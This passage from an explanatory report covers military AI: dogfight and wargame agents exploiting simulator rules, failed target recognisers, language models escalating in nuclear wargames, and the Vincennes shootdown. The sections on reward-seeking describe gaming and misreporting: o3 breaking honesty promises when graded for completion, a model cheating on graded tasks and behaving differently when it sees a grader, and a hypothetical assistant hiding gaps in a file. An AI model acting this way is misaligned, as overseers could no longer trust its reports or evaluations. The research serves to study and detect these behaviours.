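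The runner-up's record supports the idea that the rules favoured the attack. Lockheed's agent switched between three policies, each with its own shaped rewards. One policy tried to get behind the opponent, as pilots learn to do. The other two earned points for aiming at the opponent from any direction and learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The combined agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, with aggressive shots from the front and the side. Lockheed's designers chose rewards that allowed such attacks, so this was not a fully independent discovery. But they based the main rewards for the policy that chose among the three on the contest's damage rule.

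Whether the tactic would still make sense in a real aircraft depends partly on what the aircraft is worth. If debris had brought down the winner after one kill in four (an invented figure), Heron's agent would have lost about 53 more aircraft, for a total of 69 losses against 213 kills. An air force might accept three kills for each loss if the losses were cheap drones, but it would be much less willing to lose 69 pilots. Hunt similarly says that the same software could be very useful in a drone or a missile.

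The head-on attack was therefore a valid tactic in the contest but would have been a wrong lesson for a crewed fighter. That could happen without cheating or a programming error. The danger was in treating the 5–0 result as a measure of readiness for combat. David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said at the opening of the final that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use, but DeMay and colleagues later wrote that technical and cultural challenges remained.

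### From the simulator to the X-62A

The AlphaDogfight Trials had prepared for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which next put such agents in a real jet, the X-62A VISTA. This heavily modified two-seat F-16 can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The original plan included an intermediate stage with small drones, but DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme skipped it and saved a year or more.

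AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights, in which the agents stayed within the boundaries of the test airspace. DARPA said there were no major issues but that the agents' results differed in some ways from the simulations. It did not say what the differences were or how large they were, so outsiders cannot judge how well the simulator had prepared the agents.

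*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rules about overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a turn that would have broken a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before the live dogfights.

The agents faced human-flown opponents in September 2023. According to the official account, Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, they flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally met the other F-16 nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, 20 times the distance of Heron's closest passes in the simulator, at 1,200 miles per hour, which is probably their combined closing speed. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical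 software over 21 test flights.

The X-62A team wrote safety rules for the agents, and a separate safety system on the aircraft let engineers revise an agent and fly it again within hours. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* relays DARPA's statement that the agents broke none of the training rules that protect human pilots. The public accounts don't explain whether the team changed the agents' rewards, blocked forbidden commands, or did both. An agent that has learned to stay clear of other aircraft may keep doing so when its commands are no longer blocked, but one that has only had its commands blocked may not.

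Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to give the win-loss record of the dogfights on national security grounds. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, argues that asking who won misses much of what the tests were for. That is fair for a safety test, but it leaves the public with a detailed record of an agent's wins in a simulator and no record of its results in the air. The Test Pilot School's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, also said that there was no pathway for certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning.

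By 2026 the tests had moved on to live sensor data. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that experimental aircraft often fly against targets that exist only as data, because real sensor readings are noisy and incomplete and engineers prefer to solve one problem at a time. In a series called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A instead tracked a real T-38 jet with an infrared sensor, and an agent used those readings to steer into position for an attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. These tests begin to remove the perfect information that Heron's agent had. However, the company's announcement does not give the number of failed attempts, and an intercept is a simpler task than a dogfight.

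A parallel series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved rules for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Both series took place in April 2026. The X-62 still flies with a safety pilot and is due to receive a radar and more computing power next.

### Winning wargames by their rules

A computer program had won a tabletop contest in a similar way four decades earlier. In 1981, players of the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller held a tournament in which each entrant spent an imaginary trillion credits on a space fleet. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, prepared his entry with Eurisko, a program that worked from rules of thumb and could revise them. It ran simulated battles overnight, and Lenat sifted the results in the morning. He won with a great many small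 ships that hardly moved, while most players brought a balanced fleet of large ships.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to give more weight to a fleet's agility. Eurisko found that the fleet could stay agile by destroying its own damaged ships. The rules gave no value to the crews, who would drown if a real navy did this. Lenat won again, then stopped entering after the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time.

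In a 1983 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Lenat gave Eurisko about 40% of the credit for the victory and himself 60%, though the story is often told as a win for the machine alone. Most of what outsiders know about Eurisko's part in the contest comes from Lenat, so there is little independent evidence of what the program found on its own.

DARPA later looked for such loopholes on purpose. Its Gamebreaker programme, announced in May 2020, paid teams to build software that finds unfair advantages in strategy games. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* reports that Daniel Javorsek, the officer who also ran the AlphaDogfight final, hopes to use the methods to create imbalance in the Pentagon's own training wargames. Northrop Grumman had a $1 million contract to work in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator with units based on real weapons.

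A loophole in a wargame may reveal a real weakness that planners have missed or an error in the game. A missile that wins every battle could be an excellent weapon, or someone may have entered its range incorrectly. Software that only plays the game cannot tell which is true, because either would raise its win rate. Northrop's Joshua Bernstein saw value in finding errors too, since a simulated weapon can expose its developers' assumptions. The published account dates from the start of the project, and there is little public information on what Gamebreaker found.

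Chance, Pender and colleagues trained agents to play the enemy in a wargaming simulation, so that a commander could see how an opponent might respond to a plan. They did the study for Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, and described it in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a paper for a NATO meeting. In one scenario, enemy aircraft had to stop an armoured force from capturing two bridges. The trained agent won 91% of its battles, compared with 27% for a plan written by a human user.

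The agent used two tactics that sound militarily sensible. Its aircraft waited at the edge of the defenders' missile range until they could all attack the air defences together. They also hunted the planes that threatened a satellite ground station, because the station gave the agent's side periodic views of the whole battlefield. The researchers identified both tactics from maps of where the aircraft spent their time and from replays of individual battles.

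But the simulator did not model fuel, fatigue or maintenance. The simulated aircraft could wait at the edge of missile range with almost no penalty, while a real formation would be burning fuel and might have to turn back. Chance and colleagues do not raise this problem, though they acknowledge that fuel is missing and recommend also using a more detailed simulator. They also concede that a real commander might refuse the risks the agent took. A risky plan can still be useful in a tool that warns of possible enemy moves, since an enemy might try it, but it would be much more dangerous as a recommendation to one's own side.

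Their other scenario, in Command: Modern Operations, shows how much a designer has to anticipate. The agents earned a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, a method called curiosity learning. To keep units from exploring outside the map, the researchers deducted 10 points for leaving it. They also gave no reward for any step in which a unit tried to enter impossible terrain, such as a ship sailing onto land. Agents with only the curiosity bonus improved quickly but did not sustain a high win rate. Agents that combined it with ordinary rewards won 85% of the time.

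The ordinary rewards contain a possible loophole. An attack earned 5 points, and a victory earned 100 points plus one for each step left out of 10,800. An agent that attacked at every step and won at step t would collect

5t + 100 + (10,800 − t) = 10,900 + 4t

if later points counted as much as earlier ones. It would gain 4 points for every step by which it delayed the victory, although the researchers had added the time bonus to encourage quick wins. Limited ammunition would restrict this, and the study does not report that any agent did it. Still, a reviewer could find the problem with a line of algebra before spending a day and a half on training.

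Published studies of wargame agents tend to focus more on how often the agents win than on how they fail. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Cannon and Goericke (2021) trained agents for eight small scenarios with infantry, armour and artillery on a board of hexagons. *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* concluded that the agents could learn optimal or nearly optimal tactics in each. The result is encouraging, but it gives little evidence of how agents would perform in a battle for which no one has worked out the best tactics.

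### Target recognisers that failed

Training on images can cause the same problem. In December 2021 Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One on an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, had said that its training data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the program received data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence figure was 90%.

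Someone who relied on that figure would have expected 10 errors in 100 labels but gotten about 75. A network computes its confidence from patterns it learned in training, and that confidence may stay high when the picture is unlike anything in the training data. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so the angle may not be the only cause of the errors, although people often cite the case as an example of its effect. Simpson's remarks are the main public evidence, and they do not include the number of test images.

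In the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre recounts a test that the DARPA official Phil Root described to him in an interview. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people while a group of Marines walked around in front of it. Then they put the detector in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it without being seen. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for about 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed up as a fir tree.

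Even a child would have noticed a box moving across a road with giggling coming from inside. The system had learned to detect people walking, so the Marines could evade it by not looking like people walking, and they didn't need to know how the software worked. This was a single informal test, and Root's recollection omits much that an engineer would want to know, such as how well the system detected Marines who simply walked up to it.

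The most famous story about a military system learning the wrong lesson is probably false. In it, an army trains a neural network to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them, and the network works perfectly until someone tries new pictures. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In some versions the weather is reversed, and in others the network learned the time of day or the look of the film.

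The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the tank story for an online essay, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and could not trace any of them to an experiment. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remembered attending a talk about tank recognition in the early 1960s and suggesting afterwards that the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If his memory is right, people turned his objection into a finding as they retold it. Networks can learn this kind of shortcut, as the pneumonia network that identified hospitals shows, but the tank story is not good evidence that it happened to an army.

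### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Even if a detector recognises its targets as well in the field as it did in testing, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose an army is searching for mobile missile launchers, which make up 1% of the vehicles in an area. Its detector flags 95% of the launchers (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the other vehicles unflagged (its specificity).

Among 10,000 vehicles there are 100 launchers, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 495 false alarms. Out of 590 alarms, 95 are correct:

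95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

About five in six alarms are false, set off perhaps by a fuel tanker or a bus. This is because launchers are rare, and the table shows how strongly the share of false alarms depends on their rarity.

| Launchers as a share of all vehicles | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The top row is the most worrying. If developers test the detector on a collection in which half the pictures show launchers, 95% of its alarms will be correct. A commander who remembers that figure will trust the alarms far too much in a region where launchers are rare. If only 1% of pictures show launchers, the detector would need a specificity of about 99% for even half of its alarms to be correct.

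The same detector is still useful for deciding where to look, even though most of its alarms are false. An analyst who checks all 590 alarms will find 95 of the 100 launchers without examining the other 9,410 vehicles, only five of which are launchers.

Checking with a second sensor also helps. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 launchers and 25 other vehicles will set off both, and 78% of the double alarms will be correct. But if both sensors mistake the same kind of lorry for a launcher, the second false alarm will seem to confirm the first. This may easily happen with two networks trained on the same photographs.

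### Which remedies have engineers tested?

One approach is to vary the simulator so that an agent can't depend on its quirks. In Lockheed's case, identical networks gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions a second, these differences added up enough to turn a win into a loss, or the reverse. The team rounded the numbers in training so that the agent would behave alike on both kinds of hardware. The simulator had not changed, which suggests that a real aircraft and real weather could have a much larger effect.

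Pope and colleagues also added random noise to the starting positions to keep their agents from fitting the practice scenarios too closely (overfitting). In 300 evaluation fights, the first agent trained this way had 95 more wins than losses, compared with 77 for the previous agent. But the team changed other parts of the agent at the same time, so the noise may not explain the gain. They left wider variation, including imperfect information and different aircraft, for later work.

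In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) tested variation in aircraft more directly, using simulated long-range missile fights. Their agents chose a heading, altitude and speed, and a conventional flight controller turned those choices into movements of the control surfaces. One agent trained only on the F-16, and another on five types of fighter. Each then flew all five types, 960 fights on each, either with a controller tuned for that aircraft or with the F-16's controller. The table gives their win rates against an opponent that followed fixed rules.

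| Training and controller | F-16 | F/A-18 | F-22 | Average of all five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 only, tuned controller | 53% | 22% | 80% | 47% |
| F-16 only, F-16 controller | 53% | 2% | 0% | 21% |
| Five types, tuned controller | 66% | 34% | 77% | 55% |
| Five types, F-16 controller | 66% | 1% | 0.3% | 29% |

Training on more aircraft raised the average win rate from 47% to 55% and improved results even on the F-16, but it did not protect against a wrong controller on the F-22. Tuning the controller helped much more there. On the four aircraft the F-16 agent had never flown, tuning raised its average win rate from 13% to 45.5%. Engineers can inspect and adjust a conventional controller, so it may be safer to use learning only for tactical choices than to have one network do everything.

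These figures are limited because Sun and Tan could recover only the combined results of older experiments. The F-22 was also simulated, and their simulator leaves out much of electronic warfare, weather and terrain. The test shows that tactics can carry over from one simulated aircraft to another, which is easier than carrying over to a real one.

Flight tests in stages have the best practical record. The X-62A programme went from simulation to flights against simulated opponents, then to defensive flying against a human, and then to attack. The team found differences between the simulator and real flight and corrected the software without losing an aircraft. We can't tell how much of that success came from the staging, because nobody flew the agents without it. The programme also succeeded without a small-drone stage, but this doesn't show that such a stage is unnecessary, since the safety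 pilots and the X-62A's own protective system may have made up for its absence.

In Have Remy, a project to train agents to dodge missiles, engineers put only the best performers from simulation into the X-62A, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. That makes sense when flights are expensive, but the top scorers in a faulty simulator may include the agents that best exploit its faults. A team could guard against this by ranking the agents again in a second simulator with different errors before choosing which to fly.

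Tests on unfamiliar cases have been good at finding faults in image recognisers. One new set of pictures revealed the fault in the Air Force program, and eight Marines trying to evade the detector for a morning would have revealed its fault too. It is unclear from the published accounts whether retraining then fixed either system, or only taught the first to handle overhead views and the second to handle cardboard boxes.

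Comparing the same agent's results in the simulator and in the air, against similar opponents, would directly measure the simulation-to-reality gap for combat aircraft. The Air Force and DARPA have flown fights that could provide this comparison, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the outcomes are classified.

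## How do language models behave when they advise in simulated wars?

Unlike the agents in the simulated dogfights, which learned by fighting, large language models learn about war mainly from what people have written about it. Military staffs use these models to help draft plans. When researchers have put the models in charge of countries in simulated crises, they have often escalated, sometimes to nuclear weapons. But the same model can act aggressively in one game and with restraint in another, so the results are better evidence that the advice changes easily than of whether it would favor escalation or restraint in a real war.

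### What a language model learns about war

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a large collection of text. This teaches it how people write about war, which may differ from how wars go. Writers probably give more pages to crises that escalated than to those that died down, and a model could pick up the same imbalance. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) raises the possibility that models trained on Cold War books about strategy treat tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, as usable because those books often do.

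In the next stage, people rate the model's answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. Raters can tell whether advice sounds sensible, but not whether it would work in a war. A model trained on their ratings could learn to sound cautious in every situation, or to agree with whoever is asking.

Developers then train the model on tasks that software can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. The model can learn to pass the tests without doing the job, which is a form of reward hacking. A model that gives military advice therefore brings habits from coding and mathematics to questions that can't be graded in the same way, such as whether a blockade would make an enemy back down.

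### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, and some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the escalations as sudden and without a reliable pattern.

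Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts the same year, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the people and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues say, more mildly, that the models can be more aggressive and that their answers shift with the scenario. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are mostly of historical interest. But Lamparth's study gave the same decisions to a group of people, which neither Payne's games nor the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues did.

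### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, ran a tournament of two-player games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither player could see the other's choice until both had chosen.

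The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The actions were described in words, with no numbers to show their order. Sometimes the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised attack. Only that player knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight concessions were available, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

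| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

(The wins leave out games between copies of the same model.)

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it, and it lost every game against another model. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and usually won. An evaluator who had run only the open-ended games would have judged it too timid. But the comparison is based on 12 games, and Payne concedes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

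Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a final nuclear warning in one and a broad campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned each into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes list these outcomes as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text explicitly describes them as accidents. GPT-5.2 had described the campaign of strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". That is only slightly reassuring, because a player who orders nuclear strikes when accidents can escalate them also accepts the risk of something worse.

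### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of having them play a continuous game. Two international-relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which real country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for about 380,000 answers.

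In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini also recommended no escalation most often, at 58%, so its average level of aggression would not show how often it chose either extreme.

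The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. That is a strict test, since a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will give it in all five runs only 44% of the time. More worryingly, on 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 42%. An officer who asks once would see only one of those answers, with a short rationale and no sign that the next run might contradict it.

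Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves a good deal to chance. A lower setting would probably make the answers more alike without making them better. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

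Changing the acting state had a larger effect than adding pressure. Across the models, an average of 31% of answers were nuclear when the acting state was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and by little for the rest.

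The differences between countries may reflect caricature or accurate knowledge of their doctrines. Pakistan, which had the second-highest rate, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the China answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed by hand mentioned the country's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

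### A cautious Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had a language model play Russia against 15 military officers from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on this single game, which used an off-the-shelf model that the institute calls ChatGPT 4.0. The game began when a Russian drilling platform, under naval escort, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

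When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and started deniable underwater operations. The officers recognised this as the way Russia applies pressure without starting a war. The model's response divided them, with some wanting to press on and others urging restraint.

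The model never made a nuclear threat. Outside specialists on Russia found it too logical and measured for the Kremlin, which they consider more volatile and more willing to take sudden risks. The institute's instructions help explain the difference. They required the model to subtract a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home, and included nothing about pride, humiliation or a leader's temper.

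The model also made plausible-sounding mistakes. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, although Russia sells it none. A gamemaster had been checking the model's moves for obvious errors before the players saw them. A false legal claim can look like a deliberate tactic when the model plays an adversary, but if it were advising its own side, the claim would be an error that only someone who knew the treaty would notice.

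### From the game to a real crisis

GPT-5.2 was tested in both Payne's games and the study by Jensen and colleagues. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in the first, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to single questions in the second. Part of the gap arises because each game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its choices, independently each time, would do so at least once in 28% of games that long. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up of Payne's games, in which players could win or lose, remembered past betrayals and faced a rival who might strike first.

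Those rules matter in the same way as the damage rule in the dogfights. Each of Payne's games had a winner, no real city was destroyed, and the side more willing to escalate usually had the advantage, so a model that escalated may have been playing well. The rules reward escalation even more directly in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where Touchent had nine models play a country that alone has nuclear weapons and wins outright if it launches them. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model would favour a strike when striking has a downside. It is stronger evidence of how much wording matters, since some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

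The models may also detect that they are in a game. Several of Touchent's models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine chose a move when the question was framed as part of an academic game. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and "the instruction" that the opportunity might not come again, which is consistent with playing an assigned part. Someone who asks a model for advice in a real crisis gives it a different role, and these games cannot show how far its behaviour would change.

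People also escalate in wargames, partly for the same reasons. If experts would have used nuclear weapons just as freely in Payne's simulated crises, the results would reflect the game more than the models. Payne had no human players and compares the models with real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But those leaders risked the destruction of real cities, which no one risks in a simulation. Payne also acknowledges that the record covers only 80 years and only crises that ended without nuclear use, perhaps through luck.

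Lamparth and colleagues made the fairer comparison and found the models more aggressive than the humans, although those models are now obsolete and the game had no nuclear weapons. Whether current models are more aggressive than human experts is still an open question, and a good first step would be to have experts answer the same 151 scenarios. Even a model no more aggressive than the average officer could cause problems, because many staffs might consult it and get advice with the same bias, whereas officers on a staff argue with one another.

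Forecasts are easier to test than recommendations, which can't be scored when the crisis never happened. Payne compared each forecast with the opponent's move, on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The opponents were also language models, which may be easier for a language model to predict than a human enemy. Even so, the forecasts could fail at decisive moments. One turn before a deadline, when it was close to winning, Claude read an earlier empty threat from GPT-5.2 as a sign that its opponent's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

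### Learning to please the grader

A model that knows it is being tested may also try to work out what its grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research investigated whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to do this. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The trait is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

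The researchers separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. Each set had to include the users' preference as well as the grader's, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style might reasonably guess that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

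They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

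| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finished tasks | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be very honest, but mainly when it believed that honesty earned reward.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They also found that a model can recognise such an experiment and side with the user because it predicts that graders will reward that. The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Because this was a course project on a different model, it casts more doubt on how widely the result applies than on the result for o3.

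*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier, simpler model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

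If the prediction is right, varying the training may not help as much as it did in the coin game. Moving the coin around worked there because an agent that always went right no longer did well. But a model that works out what the grader rewards will do well however the tasks vary, and more variety will only reinforce that habit. What the training rewards still matters, though. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the areas it covered.

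None of these experiments involved military advice, and they give no reason to think that a reward-seeking model would favor war. The more immediate danger is an assistant that puts completing paperwork ahead of honesty. For example, it might say it will report any gap in a target file, then hide one so that the file counts as finished. Rewarding it for approved files would encourage this, as with the drone that earned points for approvals.

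Reward-seeking also makes exercises a weaker guide to operations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly flawed graded tasks. It cheated on other graded tasks, but behaved as well as the ordinary version when a user simply asked for something harmful. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

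A planning assistant with the same split could behave differently in a scored exercise than in a live headquarters, so the exercise could make it look worse or better than it is. An armed force could check for this by giving the assistant the same situation twice, labelled once as a scored exercise and once as live planning. Similar responses would be reassuring only if the assistant had believed the planning was live when told so.

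## What did automated air defence teach about trusting machines?

Air-defence crews were making life-and-death decisions with automated systems long before anyone used language models for military advice. When they shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators could compare the machine's records with what the crew had believed. The US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot both followed rules written by engineers, not learned from data. In 1988 an Aegis crew acted on a belief that their own instruments contradicted, and in 2003 Patriot crews acted on incorrect computer classifications.

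### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian F-14 fighters used the same airfield, and the airliner's course led towards the ship. About seven minutes after detecting the airliner, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

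Aegis combines a long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what the system had shown. The airliner climbed steadily and was above 13,000 feet when the captain decided to fire. It was inside a commercial air corridor, though three or four miles from the centre line. Its transponder, a radio that answers identification signals, was sending a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft use.

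The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the airliner. Early in the flight, an operator's console registered a single Mode II reply, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator had set the equipment to listen to the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into Aegis. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

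The second mistake was about altitude. The captain received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began to report, eventually by yelling, that it was descending and speeding up, though the petty officer's read-out would have shown a steady climb. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same figures on a console but passed on the reports without looking, and later testified to having reacted to trusted colleagues and not to data. The captain, who was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, had less than a minute to make the final decision.

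A Navy medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who expects an attack misperceives information that doesn't fit. The displays made this easier because the large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to turn to a smaller read-out. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

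The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. Both agreed that Aegis had the correct altitude.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis also identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe's review contradicts this, explaining that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and left that judgement to people. Aegis had supplied a correct altitude and a transponder code consistent with an airliner, but the code did not prove the aircraft was one.

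The crew trusted one another's reports too much to look at the machine's correct altitude figures. This was not quite algorithm aversion, because nobody weighed the figures and rejected them. The "F-14" label also shows how a human guess can acquire a machine's authority. Once the operator's identification was in the system, Crist wrote, it counted as positive and authoritative, although Aegis had done nothing to confirm it.

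The crew's version of events also shaped the first public account. Crowe initially told reporters that the aircraft had been diving, outside its corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. The investigation found that it had been climbing, inside the corridor, at no more than 475, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Navy planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but disciplined no one.

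### The Tornado that matched the rules

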